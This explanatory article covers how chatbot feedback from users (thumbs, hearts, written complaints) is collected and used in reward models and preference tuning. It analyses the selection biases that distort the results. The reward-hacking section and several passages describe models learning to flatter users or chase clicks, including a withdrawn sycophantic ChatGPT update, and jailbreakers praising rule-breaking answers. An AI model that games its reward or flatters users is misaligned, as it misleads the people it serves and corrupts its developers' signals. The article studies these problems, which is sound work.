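# Selection effects and strategic behavior in feedback from deployed users

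## How ratings from users reach a model's training

Feedback from deployed users consists of the reactions people give to an AI system while they use it, such as a thumbs up on a chatbot's answer, a vote between two answers, a star rating for a film, or the decision to keep code that an assistant has written. Companies collect these reactions and train later versions of their systems on them. The reactions are inexpensive and plentiful, and they come from the people the product serves. But users decide for themselves whether to react and to what, so the reactions are not a random sample like the one a pollster would draw.

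Training chatbots on feedback from their users predates ChatGPT. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that estimated at every turn how satisfied its partner was. When the estimate was high, the bot stored the partner's reply as an example to imitate. When it was low, the bot asked what it should have said instead and stored the answer. Retraining on these responses improved the bot's conversation whether it had started with a lot of conventional training data or a little. However, its partners were crowdworkers hired to chat, while users of a commercial product have no obligation to answer its questions.

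### What counts as feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a reaction the user gives on purpose. In May 2023, ChatGPT's interface had thumbs up and down buttons, a text box for comments, and checkboxes based on the aim of making answers helpful, honest and harmless (Cooper and Zafiroglu, *Constraining Participation*, 2024). Users who asked for a second answer could also rate it as better than, worse than or the same as the first.

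*Implicit feedback* is user behavior that the company interprets as a reaction to the model's output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) reports that the coding tool Cursor tracks whether its agent's edits stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports that Meta recorded whether users of its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger wrote again within ten minutes of a reply.

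The wording of a user's next message can also serve as implicit feedback, but results from using it are mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) searched two public collections of chat logs for such feedback and tested whether its content could improve a model. It helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *WildReward* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its scoring models, which have 4 or 8 billion parameters and were trained directly on users' reactions, outperformed 70-billion-parameter scoring models on standard benchmarks. However, these benchmarks measure how well a model picks the better of two answers, which can improve without any chatbot yet writing better ones.

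Explicit feedback also differs in whether it rates one answer, as a thumbs down does, or compares two. A vote between two answers doesn't show whether either was good. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only the better of the alternatives shown, but that developers usually train on comparisons anyway. In Lambert's example of a vote in ChatGPT, the two answers had almost the same content, so the vote carried little information.

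Much of the data for the best-known models comes from paid annotators rather than from either kind of user click. Annotators work through batches of prompts under written instructions that, according to Lambert, cover corner cases and priorities in intricate detail. They are expensive (Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000), and they disagree with one another. In one of Meta's experiments, reward models trained on annotators' choices matched a single annotator's verdict only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 73 percent where three annotators had agreed. With annotators, the company can choose which conversations get rated, including the dull ones, instead of relying on whatever moves users to click. Meta made annotators' comparisons its main training signal and gave users' reactions a supporting role because the reactions stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

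### From a click to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to convert a bread recipe from cups to grams, notices that the figure for flour is wrong, and clicks thumbs down. The click produces a log entry with three parts used for training: the prompt (including the conversation so far), the response, and the label "down". Companies often keep more than that. When a user clicks a thumb, Anthropic stores the entire conversation and its settings for up to five years, and removes the link to the user's identity before using it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation attached to a thumb even if the user has otherwise opted out of training.

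Not every log entry ends up in training. A company may use some entries only to monitor its product. Arize, a firm that sells monitoring software, reported on a talk by OpenAI's Stuart Sy about a system that combines ratings, bug reports and support tickets with corrections that a language model finds in the conversations of users who allow training. Those corrections increased the usable feedback two- to threefold. Staff then look for clusters of similar complaints and fix the cause, which may be in ordinary software rather than the model. A company may also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to decide whether to release a new version, or it may train on user feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with other comparison data, to train the reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to make things up.

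Developers train a *reward model* on past feedback to predict how people would rate a response. They need one because training requires scores for millions of new responses that no human has seen. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. This number can serve as all or part of the *reward signal*, the quantity that training is designed to increase.

For votes, developers usually link scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The chance that answer A beats answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

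$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the corrected recipe has a score of 1.5 and the faulty one 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives the corrected recipe a 73 percent chance of winning the vote. Equal scores would give 50 percent, and a difference of 2 would give 88 percent. Training starts from the votes and adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to that choice, so it is 0.31 for a vote for the corrected recipe and 1.31 for a vote for the faulty one. If 73 of 100 voters pick the corrected recipe, the best-fitting difference is about 1. If a different group of voters split evenly on the same two recipes, it would be 0.

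This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so scores for different prompts can't be directly compared. Nie and colleagues encountered this problem when they used low average scores to find hard prompts. Longer conversations scored lower whatever their quality, and the method selected four times too many role-play and romantic chats.

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one response without comparing it to another. Meta handled this case with classifiers, each of which predicts the chance that a user will give a particular reaction after a given response. The label is 1 if the reaction occurs and 0 if it does not, so in the thumbs-up classifier's data, a satisfied user who does not click gets the same label as a dissatisfied one.

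### From scores to a changed model

*Preference tuning* adjusts a language model to favor responses that people rated well over those they rated badly. One way to do this is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the answers are scored using reward signals, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. These signals can include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI described this procedure for ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and added that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's behavior.

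Developers usually hold the model on a leash while they do this. In the standard objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), training maximizes

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that change is penalized. The reward model's scores become unreliable for answers unlike those it was trained on.

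In rejection sampling, a gentler method, developers generate several answers to each prompt, score them with the reward model, and train the language model to imitate the best one if its score clears a threshold. Meta used its thumbs-up and continuation classifiers only in rejection sampling, as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one of two other methods that don't use a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Each answer's score is the change in its log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by $\beta$, and DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and pairs in which the rejected answer currently has the higher score get the most weight.

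*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from labels on single answers, so it could use the thumbs down on the recipe as it is. KTO pushes the scores of desirable answers above a reference point and the scores of undesirable answers below it. The reference point estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted since training began. The push weakens when an answer's score is already far from that point in either direction.

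KTO also suits thumbs ratings because it doesn't need equal numbers of ups and downs. Developers can weight the rarer label more heavily. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90 percent of the desirable examples when training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and still did better than DPO. Their data came from existing academic preference sets that they had split into single labels, not from the buttons of a live product, so the experiment could not test what happens if the people who click differ from those who don't. The fading push makes KTO ignore many mislabeled examples, but also some correct ones that are merely hard to learn.

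### The release test and the next version

Before OpenAI releases a changed model to everyone, it runs automated tests, hands-on trials by its own experts and safety checks. It then runs an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new model while others keep the old one, and compares the groups' thumbs ratings, votes between answers and patterns of use. In its own A/B tests, Meta typically gave each arm 10 percent of traffic and read the results after a week. It measured how regularly people used the chat characters ("breadth") and how much active users used them ("depth"). Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on both.

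The same kind of click can be used both to train a model and to test it, so an error in what users reward may affect both steps. This happened with the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users.

After release, the new version starts to collect its own feedback, and developers have good reason to use recent data. A Meta reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in that month's batch of logged conversations with 72.5 percent accuracy. On the October batch, its accuracy was 57.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. Retraining with the October data restored it to 72.1 percent. Recent prompts also help. Reinforcement learning on conversations with the latest model raised engagement depth by 10.6 percent compared with training on conversations with older ones. Results like these encourage companies to use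 short training cycles, and Cursor's now take about five hours. These cycles also create a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs shape the data on which its next version trains. For example, if the next version gets the flour right but hides its uncertainty about the yeast, the new feedback will reflect users' reactions to that answer.

### Reward hacking

All of these training methods raise a score that stands in for what the developers want. *Reward hacking* means raising that score in ways its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this with two functions: a true objective $r^*$, which nobody can observe directly, and a proxy $\tilde r$ built from ratings or automatic checks. Hacking occurs when training shifts a model toward outputs that score higher on $\tilde r$ and lower on $r^*$. The model does not have to intend this. In an example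 from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a reward model may have learned to score length or style because these accompanied good ratings in its data. Training against that reward model will then produce length and style.

Proxy and objective tend to rise together early on, so it is hard to tell when they begin to separate. Meta passed that point with the twelfth version of its model. The reward model for user traffic scored the new version's answers above the old one's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, while successful versions had scored between 50 and 65 percent. In the A/B test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues diagnosed overfitting and now treat anything above 65 percent as a warning. However, engagement is also only a proxy for whether the conversations helped people, so the test would not have caught a model that raised engagement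 without helping them.

The same team had particular trouble with users' thumbs ratings. People tended to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, while exchanging thanks and good wishes, and to skip it when the model asked a useful clarifying question. A model that maximizes predicted thumbs up would therefore learn to flatter users and to give long answers when it should ask a question. For this reason, Meta kept these signals out of direct reinforcement learning.

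How much a rise in the reward signal reflects a better model therefore depends on three facts about the ratings that no training method provides. The first is which users respond. The user who got the wrong flour figure might have closed the window without rating the answer, as others did. The second is why they respond. They may want to report an error or to push the next version in a direction they favor. The third is how the system influences their ratings, since a confident enough answer might have drawn a thumbs up for the same wrong figure.

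## Who gives feedback, and about which conversations

Most of a chatbot's answers get no rating. In Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, users can press and hold an answer to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, put the *response rate*, the share of interactions that receive feedback, at about 0.1 percent of the assistant's messages. A million random messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers raised the proportion to 10 percent in the million examples they used to train a reward model. This gave the model enough hearts to learn from, but the hearts still came only from the users who chose to give them and the conversations in which they did so.

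A user leaves a heart only if they are someone who presses such buttons, they care enough about the conversation to react, and something prompts them at a particular moment. Each of these conditions can skew the data on its own. A company could hear from a representative sample of its users but only about their most emotional conversations. Even with a representative sample of conversations, every rating could be attached to the wrong message.

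### Which people respond

Cooper and Zafiroglu asked ChatGPT users when and why they rate answers, though their survey dates from May 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT. They recruited the 526 respondents through their own social media accounts, forums for developers and ChatGPT enthusiasts, and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Of the respondents, 76 percent had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, 63 percent had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29 percent had written a comment. Among those who used the thumbs, 53 percent said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT.

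That differs greatly from one message in a thousand, partly because people reported on occasions of use, each of which may contain many messages. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from recruitment, since Cooper and Zafiroglu wanted people who give feedback and screened Prolific's members with a question about it. They warn that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users or even the users who give ratings. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63 percent were men, and 41 percent had used tools for AI, machine learning or data science before ChatGPT.

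Within the sample, daily users were more likely than others to click thumbs, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak (0.17 and 0.15 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1). Heavy users would supply a disproportionate share of ratings even if they were no more likely to click, because they see more answers. Among the 78 respondents who had never used the feedback features, the most common explanation, given by about a third, was that they hadn't known about them.

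The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of ChatGPT, report a bug or suggest a feature. Social and ethical concerns came last among the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this focus on performance to the interface. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked for reports of risks and harms and ran a competition, with prizes of $500 in credits, for feedback submitted through a free-form questionnaire. By May 2024, a menu of preset complaints had replaced the text box that users saw in the product after clicking thumbs down. Users couldn't discuss ratings with one another. People who didn't use ChatGPT, including anyone harmed by what someone else had made with it, couldn't give feedback through the product.

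This explanation is plausible, but the survey can't establish it because every respondent had the same buttons. People who follow AI closely may care most about performance whatever the buttons look like.

Much more is known about who uses chatbots than about who rates them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, that the early surplus of men had shrunk dramatically, and that use was growing faster in lower-income countries. OpenAI also ranks countries by messages sent per person. These figures don't show how raters differ from other users in age, country, language or paid status. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that respondents' region was associated with whether they wrote comments, but their sample is too unusual to show which regions give ChatGPT the most feedback. OpenAI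 could find out from its own logs, but when Cooper and Zafiroglu wrote, it had not made the number or characteristics of its raters freely available.

The gap matters because groups may differ in how readily they click as well as in what they think. If users in one country press thumbs down more readily than users elsewhere, a reward model could learn to score answers in their language lower.

The mix of raters can also change over time, which makes trends in volunteered ratings hard to interpret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user comes away with distorted beliefs or hands moral judgments and personal decisions over to the AI. In conversations that users had submitted with feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially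 after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the increase to the new models, because different people might have started giving feedback or users might have come to trust AI more.

### Which conversations attract ratings

Hearts on Meta AI cluster in companionship (which Han and colleagues call "AI bonding"), recommendations and personal writing. This may be because people feel more grateful for help with a wedding toast than for help converting cups to grams.

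How much this skews the feedback depends on what people use the product for. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing account for nearly 80 percent of ChatGPT conversations, and self-expression for only a small share. If ChatGPT's users reacted the way Meta AI's do, companionship would make up a far larger share of feedback than of usage.

Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even when the assistant is right to refuse, so Han and colleagues' reward model gave some valid refusals low scores. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely reduced the problem. The team therefore kept those examples and used a separate safety score to counteract it.

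In the two collections of chat logs that Liu and colleagues searched, users complained mostly about poor answers rather than refused requests. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of the answers and were about equally common before written praise, before written criticism and in randomly chosen exchanges. A refusal can therefore reduce the number of hearts a model receives without producing many complaints.

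Praise also means different things in different datasets. One of Liu and colleagues' collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors test models against each other. The other, WildChat, comes from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The requests that led to praise were better written on average than a random sample in WildChat, but worse in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to do something its rules forbid, and these users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A training method that rewards praised responses would have reinforced the rule-breaking.

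Ratings also vary with the kind of request. Messages that ask for information or advice score higher than messages that ask ChatGPT to produce something, both in direct user feedback and on a classifier that estimates satisfaction, according to a passage from Chatterji and colleagues quoted in National Review. The classifier doesn't need anyone to click, so its agreement with the ratings is some evidence that selective clicking doesn't fully explain the difference. But satisfaction is hard to read from a transcript. Human annotators who judged the quality of interactions for the study agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), according to a commentary, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*. Companies therefore can't easily fill in the missing ratings by having someone read the unrated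 conversations.

In the Claude data, rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher proportion of thumbs up than the baseline. Users may like these conversations more, or those who like them may be especially likely to rate them, while those who feel uneasy leave without rating. We can't tell which from the ratings alone. Such conversations are also concentrated in personal matters, as Meta AI's hearts are. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 percent of those on software development.

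### The moment that prompts a click

Users of Meta AI often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, and Nie and colleagues saw the same habit with thumbs up on Meta's chat characters. But the log attaches the reaction to a single message. Suppose the assistant fixes a cover letter in its third answer, and the user says thanks and puts a heart on the goodbye in the sixth. In the training data, the goodbye is labeled 1 and the fixed letter 0. The reward model's input includes up to ten turns of earlier conversation, but it still learns to score the goodbye highly.

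Even so, hearts carry some information about whether people like the product. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs up was associated with 5 percent higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7 percent lower odds. The analysis controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images. But enthusiastic people may both click more and stay longer, whatever the answers are like. The association is also weaker than it first looks, because an increase of 10 points is 100 times the average of 0.1 percent.

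A rating can also come too early, because users usually rate an answer when they read it, before they have acted on it. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it soon afterwards. These cases are known only because the users returned to the same conversation and said so. A thumbs up given when the draft appeared would have recorded a success. ChatGPT's interface in 2023 made this worse, because users couldn't change a rating after submitting it, even if they later found that the answer was wrong.

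### Feedback written into the conversation

People who never click a feedback button may still tell the chatbot what they think. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) proposed collecting remarks such as "thank you!" and "that's wrong", as well as cases where the user rephrases a question. A satisfied user may simply move on to the next question, but the study excluded such cases as ambiguous.

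By this measure, feedback is common. Liu and colleagues labeled users' messages in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. Even among second messages, 43 of 74 from Chatbot Arena and 30 of 34 from WildChat contained it. These rates are far higher than 0.1 percent, but they measure something different. The researchers counted any request for something missing, such as a label on a chart's axis, as negative feedback. They also took the Arena conversations from an earlier project that had selected them because they contained feedback, which inflates the Arena figure. The method also misses the reactions of users who leave after the first answer, because they write no second message.

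Hearts are also always positive, while most of the written remarks point out a fault and few contain praise. A company that counted hearts and a company that read messages could therefore form opposite impressions of the same chatbot.

Written feedback is hard to extract. In Liu and colleagues' study, two of the annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (a kappa of 0.70), but GPT-4o-mini, which the study used to automate the search, found only 36 percent of the feedback in fully labeled conversations. About 40 percent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

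Users' comments are often vague. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) tended to write instructions like "Improve the flow", and several said they could tell that an answer was wrong but struggled to explain why. Corrections therefore probably overrepresent faults that are easy to name, such as a wrong date.

Written feedback is noisy, but Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that it contains information that models can't supply for themselves. They tested this by having a model revise a faulty answer twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it.

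One version of the experiment used planted faults. A model took good answers to 500 difficult prompts and swapped cause and effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or reversed a logical condition. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deletes every user account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model also wrote the complaints. The other version used 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B revised the answers, and a third model checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint.

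| Source of the fault | Revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversation | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversation | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The complaint helped in every case. The larger model found most of the planted faults without a complaint, which suggests that complaints about such faults will become less useful as models improve. But it still gained 19 percentage points from real complaints.

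Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. They included only cases in which the complaint had made the difference, so the revision written with the complaint was always the right choice. For real complaints, the judge chose correctly 34 percent of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and 54 percent when Qwen3-8B had. A company that used such a judge to filter feedback would often discard the most useful corrections.

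Models seem to have more trouble recognizing fixes they couldn't have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's repairs of planted faults, it chose correctly 88 percent of the time for faults it could fix without help, and 72 percent of the time for faults it needed the complaint to fix.

This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues had disappointing results when they tried to improve a model with written feedback. In their Arena data, a reward model scored answers rewritten using the complaint above answers written afresh in only 19 percent of comparisons. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48 percent. The first evaluation therefore missed much of the benefit, though 48 percent is still no better than a tie.

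The results for planted faults are more reliable than those for real complaints. Human checkers largely agreed with the automatic verdicts on planted faults (kappa = 0.81) but agreed much less on real complaints (kappa = 0.24), partly because a remark like "that's wrong" doesn't indicate what a correct answer would be.

The real complaints were also filtered by a model, which judged that only 47.9 percent of them would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected individual preferences, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training on that complaint could make the chatbot leave cheese out of pasta recipes for all users.

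These conversations are themselves a selected sample. They come from a collection of over 2.3 million, which the same researchers introduced in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024). The collection combines public research datasets with chats from volunteers who install a browser extension, and the 2026 experiment used only the English conversations. The users had all agreed to share their conversations or were taking part in a study, so they may explain themselves more patiently than the average customer.

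### Songs and product reviews

None of this work shows what the silent users thought. Research on older consumer products comes closer, because researchers could sometimes get opinions from people who would not have volunteered them.

The best-known case comes from Yahoo's internet radio service, whose ratings Benjamin Marlin and Richard Zemel used in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (2009). Listeners had rated songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of them also rated ten songs that Yahoo had picked at random. The random songs received much lower ratings. People had mostly been rating music they liked, so the volunteered ratings overstated how much listeners would have liked the catalog as a whole. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, because the chance of getting a rating depends on what the rating would have been.

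The size of this effect probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. A listener can often tell from the artist's name whether a song is worth playing, but a chatbot's user has to read an answer before knowing whether it's any good. But users do choose their topics, and they're likely to return to the ones that went well before. The method carries over better, since a company could ask randomly chosen users to rate randomly chosen answers and compare the results with the ratings users give unprompted.

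Online reviews show a different distortion. Many Amazon products have a lot of five-star reviews, a smaller cluster of one-star reviews and few in between. *On Self-Selection Biases in Online Product Reviews* (Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang, 2017) traces this to two causes. People buy products they expect to like, which raises the scores. Buyers with strong opinions are also more likely to write a review than buyers with moderate ones, which leaves few scores in the middle. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers had everyone in a group rate the same music CD. Most of those scores fell near the middle, while the CD's Amazon reviews were concentrated at the extremes.

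Both causes have counterparts in chatbots. People who find a chatbot useless stop using it and so stop rating it, and a mildly useful answer gives users little reason to click. But the pull toward extremes may be weaker than in product reviews, because a thumbs rating is private and takes a second, while a reviewer writes for other shoppers and may want to warn or impress them. The pull is also harder to detect. On a five-star scale, a shortage of middle ratings is visible. With only a thumbs up and a thumbs down, a user who found the answer passable and one who never noticed the buttons both appear in the log as having given no rating.

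## How selective feedback distorts averages and rewards, and how to correct it

Suppose users have a million conversations with a chatbot and are satisfied with 80 percent of them. Satisfied users click thumbs up 0.5 percent of the time, and dissatisfied users click thumbs down 4 percent of the time. The log will then contain 4,000 thumbs up (0.5 percent of 800,000) and 8,000 thumbs down (4 percent of 200,000). Anyone who divides the thumbs up by the 12,000 total clicks will conclude that users were satisfied with 33 percent of conversations. This estimate is 47 points too low, even though every click was accurate, because dissatisfied users were eight times as likely to click.

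The invented click rates give a simple example for calculating *selection bias*, the error that arises because interactions with feedback differ from those without it.

### The bias formula

Let $Y$ be 1 if a conversation satisfied the user and 0 if it didn't, and let $r$ be the probability that the user rates it (a different $r$ from the reward model's score). True satisfaction is $E[Y]$, the average over all conversations. Among the rated conversations, each kind of conversation appears in proportion to its $r$, so the average there is $E[rY]/E[r]$. Subtracting the truth gives the bias:

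$$\frac{E[rY]}{E[r]} - E[Y] = \frac{E[rY]-E[r]\,E[Y]}{E[r]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(r,Y)}{E[r]}$$

In the example, $E[r]$ is 0.012, because 1.2 percent of conversations get a rating. $E[rY]$ is 0.004, the share that get a thumbs up. The covariance is therefore $0.004 - 0.012 \times 0.8 = -0.0056$, and dividing by 0.012 gives −0.467, which is the drop from 80 to 33 percent.

A low response rate does not by itself bias the average. If satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked equally often, the covariance would be zero, and even a response rate of 0.1 percent would give the right average, apart from random noise. The bias depends on the ratio of the two click rates, which is easiest to see in odds. The true odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1, but satisfied users click one eighth as often as dissatisfied users, so the odds in the log are 4/8 to 1, or 1 to 2, which is 33 percent satisfied. Doubling both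 click rates would double the number of ratings without changing that percentage.

Statisticians classify missing data by what the gaps depend on. Ratings are missing completely at random if every conversation has the same chance of getting one. They are "missing at random", a confusing name, if the chance depends only on things the company can observe, such as the topic. Among conversations on the same topic, clicking then has nothing to do with satisfaction. If clicking depends on satisfaction even then, the ratings are missing not at random, like those of Yahoo's radio listeners. The example belongs to this last kind, which is also the hardest to correct, because many different situations produce the same log:

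| True satisfaction | Click rate if satisfied | Click rate if dissatisfied | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 4% | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 33% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Analyzing the counts cannot distinguish these situations. The log shows only that at least 4,000 conversations went well and at least 8,000 went badly, so true satisfaction is between 0.4 and 99.2 percent. Narrowing that range requires an assumption or other data.

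### Comparing two models

A company might accept that the 33 percent figure is wrong and still use the score to compare versions. This works as long as the ratio of click rates is the same for both versions, because the factor of one eighth applies to both and the better one still scores higher.

But a new version can change how often people click. Suppose its warmer tone leaves everyone exactly as satisfied as before but makes satisfied users click 0.64 percent of the time instead of 0.5. Thumbs up rise from 4,000 to 5,120, thumbs down stay at 8,000, and the score rises to 39 percent. With fixed click rates, the score would have risen that much only if true satisfaction had gone from 80 to almost 84 percent. Such an increase in clicking is realistic. When Han and colleagues trained a version of Meta AI to earn more hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 28 percent in a live test, and the change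 they noticed most in the answers was a more positive and bubbly tone.

Random assignment gives both versions the same kinds of users, but it doesn't solve this because the tone affects their feedback after they are assigned. Looking at thumbs up and thumbs down separately helps somewhat. A real improvement to 84 percent would have cut thumbs down to about 6,500, while the warmer tone left them at 8,000. However, a tone that also made dissatisfied users more forgiving would reduce thumbs down too, and the counts would then look like those of a better model.

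### Why more ratings don't help

Collecting more data reduces random error but not selection bias. Ten million conversations at the original click rates would produce 120,000 ratings and again a score of 33 percent. The usual 95 percent margin of error would fall from 0.8 points to under 0.3, so the company would become more confident in the same wrong number. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox.

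Meng rewrites the bias formula as a product of three terms:

$$\text{sample average} - \text{true average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between a conversation's value and whether it is in the sample, $f$ is the fraction of all conversations that are in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values. In the example, the three factors are −0.129, 9.07 and 0.4, and their product is again −0.467. The identity follows from algebra and holds for any sample, random or not.

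It separates the quality of the data from the quantity. In a random sample, $\rho$ is typically around $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size for a population of $N$, or 0.001 for a million conversations. The correlation in the example is 129 times as large, so the error is also 129 times what a random sample of 12,000 would typically produce. As the population grows, $1/\sqrt{N}$ falls while people's clicking habits stay the same, so this ratio is higher for larger products. Meng calls this the law of large populations.

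Even a tiny correlation between people's answers and whether those answers are recorded can make a large sample much less accurate. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and appearing in the data of a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, which means that the survey very slightly underrepresented Trump's voters. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would be only as accurate as answers from a random sample of about 400. By the same measure, the 12,000 clicks in the example are less accurate than one random rating. A single rating can only give an estimate of 0 or 100 percent, but its typical error is 40 percentage points, compared with 47 for the clicks.

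The same pattern appeared in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. *Big data, big problems* (2021) discusses two very large American surveys that reported far smaller margins of error than a small Axios–Ipsos poll but were far more biased. It objects that Meng's framework accounts only for error from who is in the sample. Meng's identity does assume that the recorded values are right. A thumbs up breaks this assumption if it means "goodbye" or comes from a user who hasn't noticed that the figure for flour is wrong.

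A company also can't estimate $\rho$ from its own ratings, because they come only from people who responded. Meng could calculate it only because the election results later showed how people had voted. A chatbot company never learns how users would have rated the conversations they left unrated.

### What a reward model learns from silence

Selection affects training as well as averages, because a reward model trained on hearts or thumbs up treats every unrated message as a negative example. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for data in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be either positive or negative. They compare such data to medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed, so a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it.

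A model trained on such labels learns to predict clicks. If only satisfied users give hearts, the chance of a heart for a message $x$ is

$$P(\text{heart} \mid x) = P(\text{satisfied} \mid x) \times e(x)$$

where $e(x)$ is the chance that a satisfied user clicks. When $e(x)$ is the same for every message, counting silence as a negative does surprisingly little harm. All the scores are too low by the same factor, so they still rank messages correctly, and dividing by that factor recovers the true probabilities. The ranking also survives if users click more readily the more likely a message is to satisfy, since the two terms then rise together.

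It doesn't generally survive if $e(x)$ varies for other reasons. Suppose a recipe conversion satisfies 95 percent of users, and 0.1 percent of those satisfied users leave a heart, while a wedding toast satisfies 70 percent, and 0.6 percent of those leave one. The reward model will score the toast more than four times as high, and more data would only make it predict hearts more precisely. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) describes a similar problem in recommender systems. The chance of a click is the chance that the user saw the item multiplied by its relevance, so the items with the most clicks needn't be the most relevant.

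A difference in feedback rates between topics may do limited harm in training, because methods such as rejection sampling compare answers to the same prompt, so an answer about the toast is never compared with one about the recipe. A difference between two answers to the same prompt is more serious. If a plain conversion satisfies 95 percent of users and 0.1 percent of those leave a heart, its score is 0.00095. A chattier answer that satisfies only 90 percent but gets hearts from 0.15 percent of them scores 0.00135, and training will favor it.

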